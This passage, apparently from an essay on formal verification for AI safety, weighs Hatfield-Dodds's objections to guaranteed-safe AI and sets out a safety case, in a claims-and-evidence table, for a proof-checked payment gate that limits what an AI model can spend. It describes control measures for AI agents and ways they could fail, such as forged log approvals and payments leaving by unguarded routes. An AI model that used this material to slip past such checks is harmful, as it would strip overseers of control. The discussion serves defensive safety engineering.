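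His first objection is that model weights are intractable to reason about. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and proofs that treat computer arithmetic as exact don't apply to the real model. Results from network verifiers since then mostly support him. Claude's 180 million lines of proof don't contradict him, because they are about conventional code, where programmers chose a structure that a proof can follow.

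Secondly, he argues that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, because developers have to convince people that the environment model is accurate enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. The 16 bugs in verified distributed systems are good evidence for this, since most came from assumptions about the systems' surroundings. But writing a proof can also help with threat modelling. To prove that the gate works, an engineer has to write down the assumptions that log entries are genuine and that no other program can reach the bank, and that list is a useful start for finding threats.

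Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to proposals to build verified software instead of generally capable AI. He expects such software to do worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He also thinks that an AI built only as a tool won't stay one, because somebody will write a loop that keeps asking it which action to take next. Easier proofs slightly weaken the first point, since AI systems can now write verified programs for more tasks. But nobody can write out the steps for recognizing a misleading email, as people did for compiling C in CompCert. A verified gate can restrict the agent that such a loop creates, but only if whoever builds the loop also installs the gate.

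### The proof as part of a safety case

People who decide whether to deploy a system need a way to combine a proof with other evidence. In aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, they often use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of what they might look like for advanced AI.

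A safety case breaks a general claim into smaller ones, and explains for each why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published example for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument in between. Attaching the certificate for the payment gate to the claim "the assistant is safe" would be the same mistake. A better case for the assistant might start like this:

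| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The gate sends no large payment without an approval in the log | Machine-checked proof |
| The proof is valid | Two independently written checkers accept it, and someone has read the list of axioms |
| The certified code is the code that runs | A cryptographic fingerprint that the computer checks before it starts |
| Money can't leave by another route | A review of who holds the bank password, and a daily comparison with the bank statement |
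| Entries in the log are genuine | Access controls, and a hired team that tried to forge an approval |
| The rule prevents the losses the company fears | The finance manager's judgement of sample runs, and a search for loopholes |

The proof fully supports only the first claim, but for that claim it is far stronger evidence than any number of clean tests the company could afford. The company can therefore spend its testing budget on the other rows, where the bugs in verified systems have turned up.

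Feakins and colleagues also argue that safety cases for AI concentrate too much on the moment of deployment. An aircraft engine, they say, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and passing its tests is only one part of the argument for its safety. Static verification fits this approach well when developers plan for it early. The decision to send every payment through a gate makes the proof possible. A company that first considers verification the week before launch will probably find that payments leave its system by several routes.

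Ordinary safety engineering starts with the hazards. The company would list the ways it could lose money, such as split invoices, direct debits and forged approvals, and then decide how to control each one. Someone who starts with the proof tends to list the hazards the proof covers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticizes safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, throughout development, but they recognize the danger of "paper safety", where the document exists mainly to approve a decision somebody has already made. A formal proof could make this worse, because few managers will feel qualified to question it. But they can question the rest of the table, and should do so again whenever the assistant gets a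 new tool or the company changes banks.
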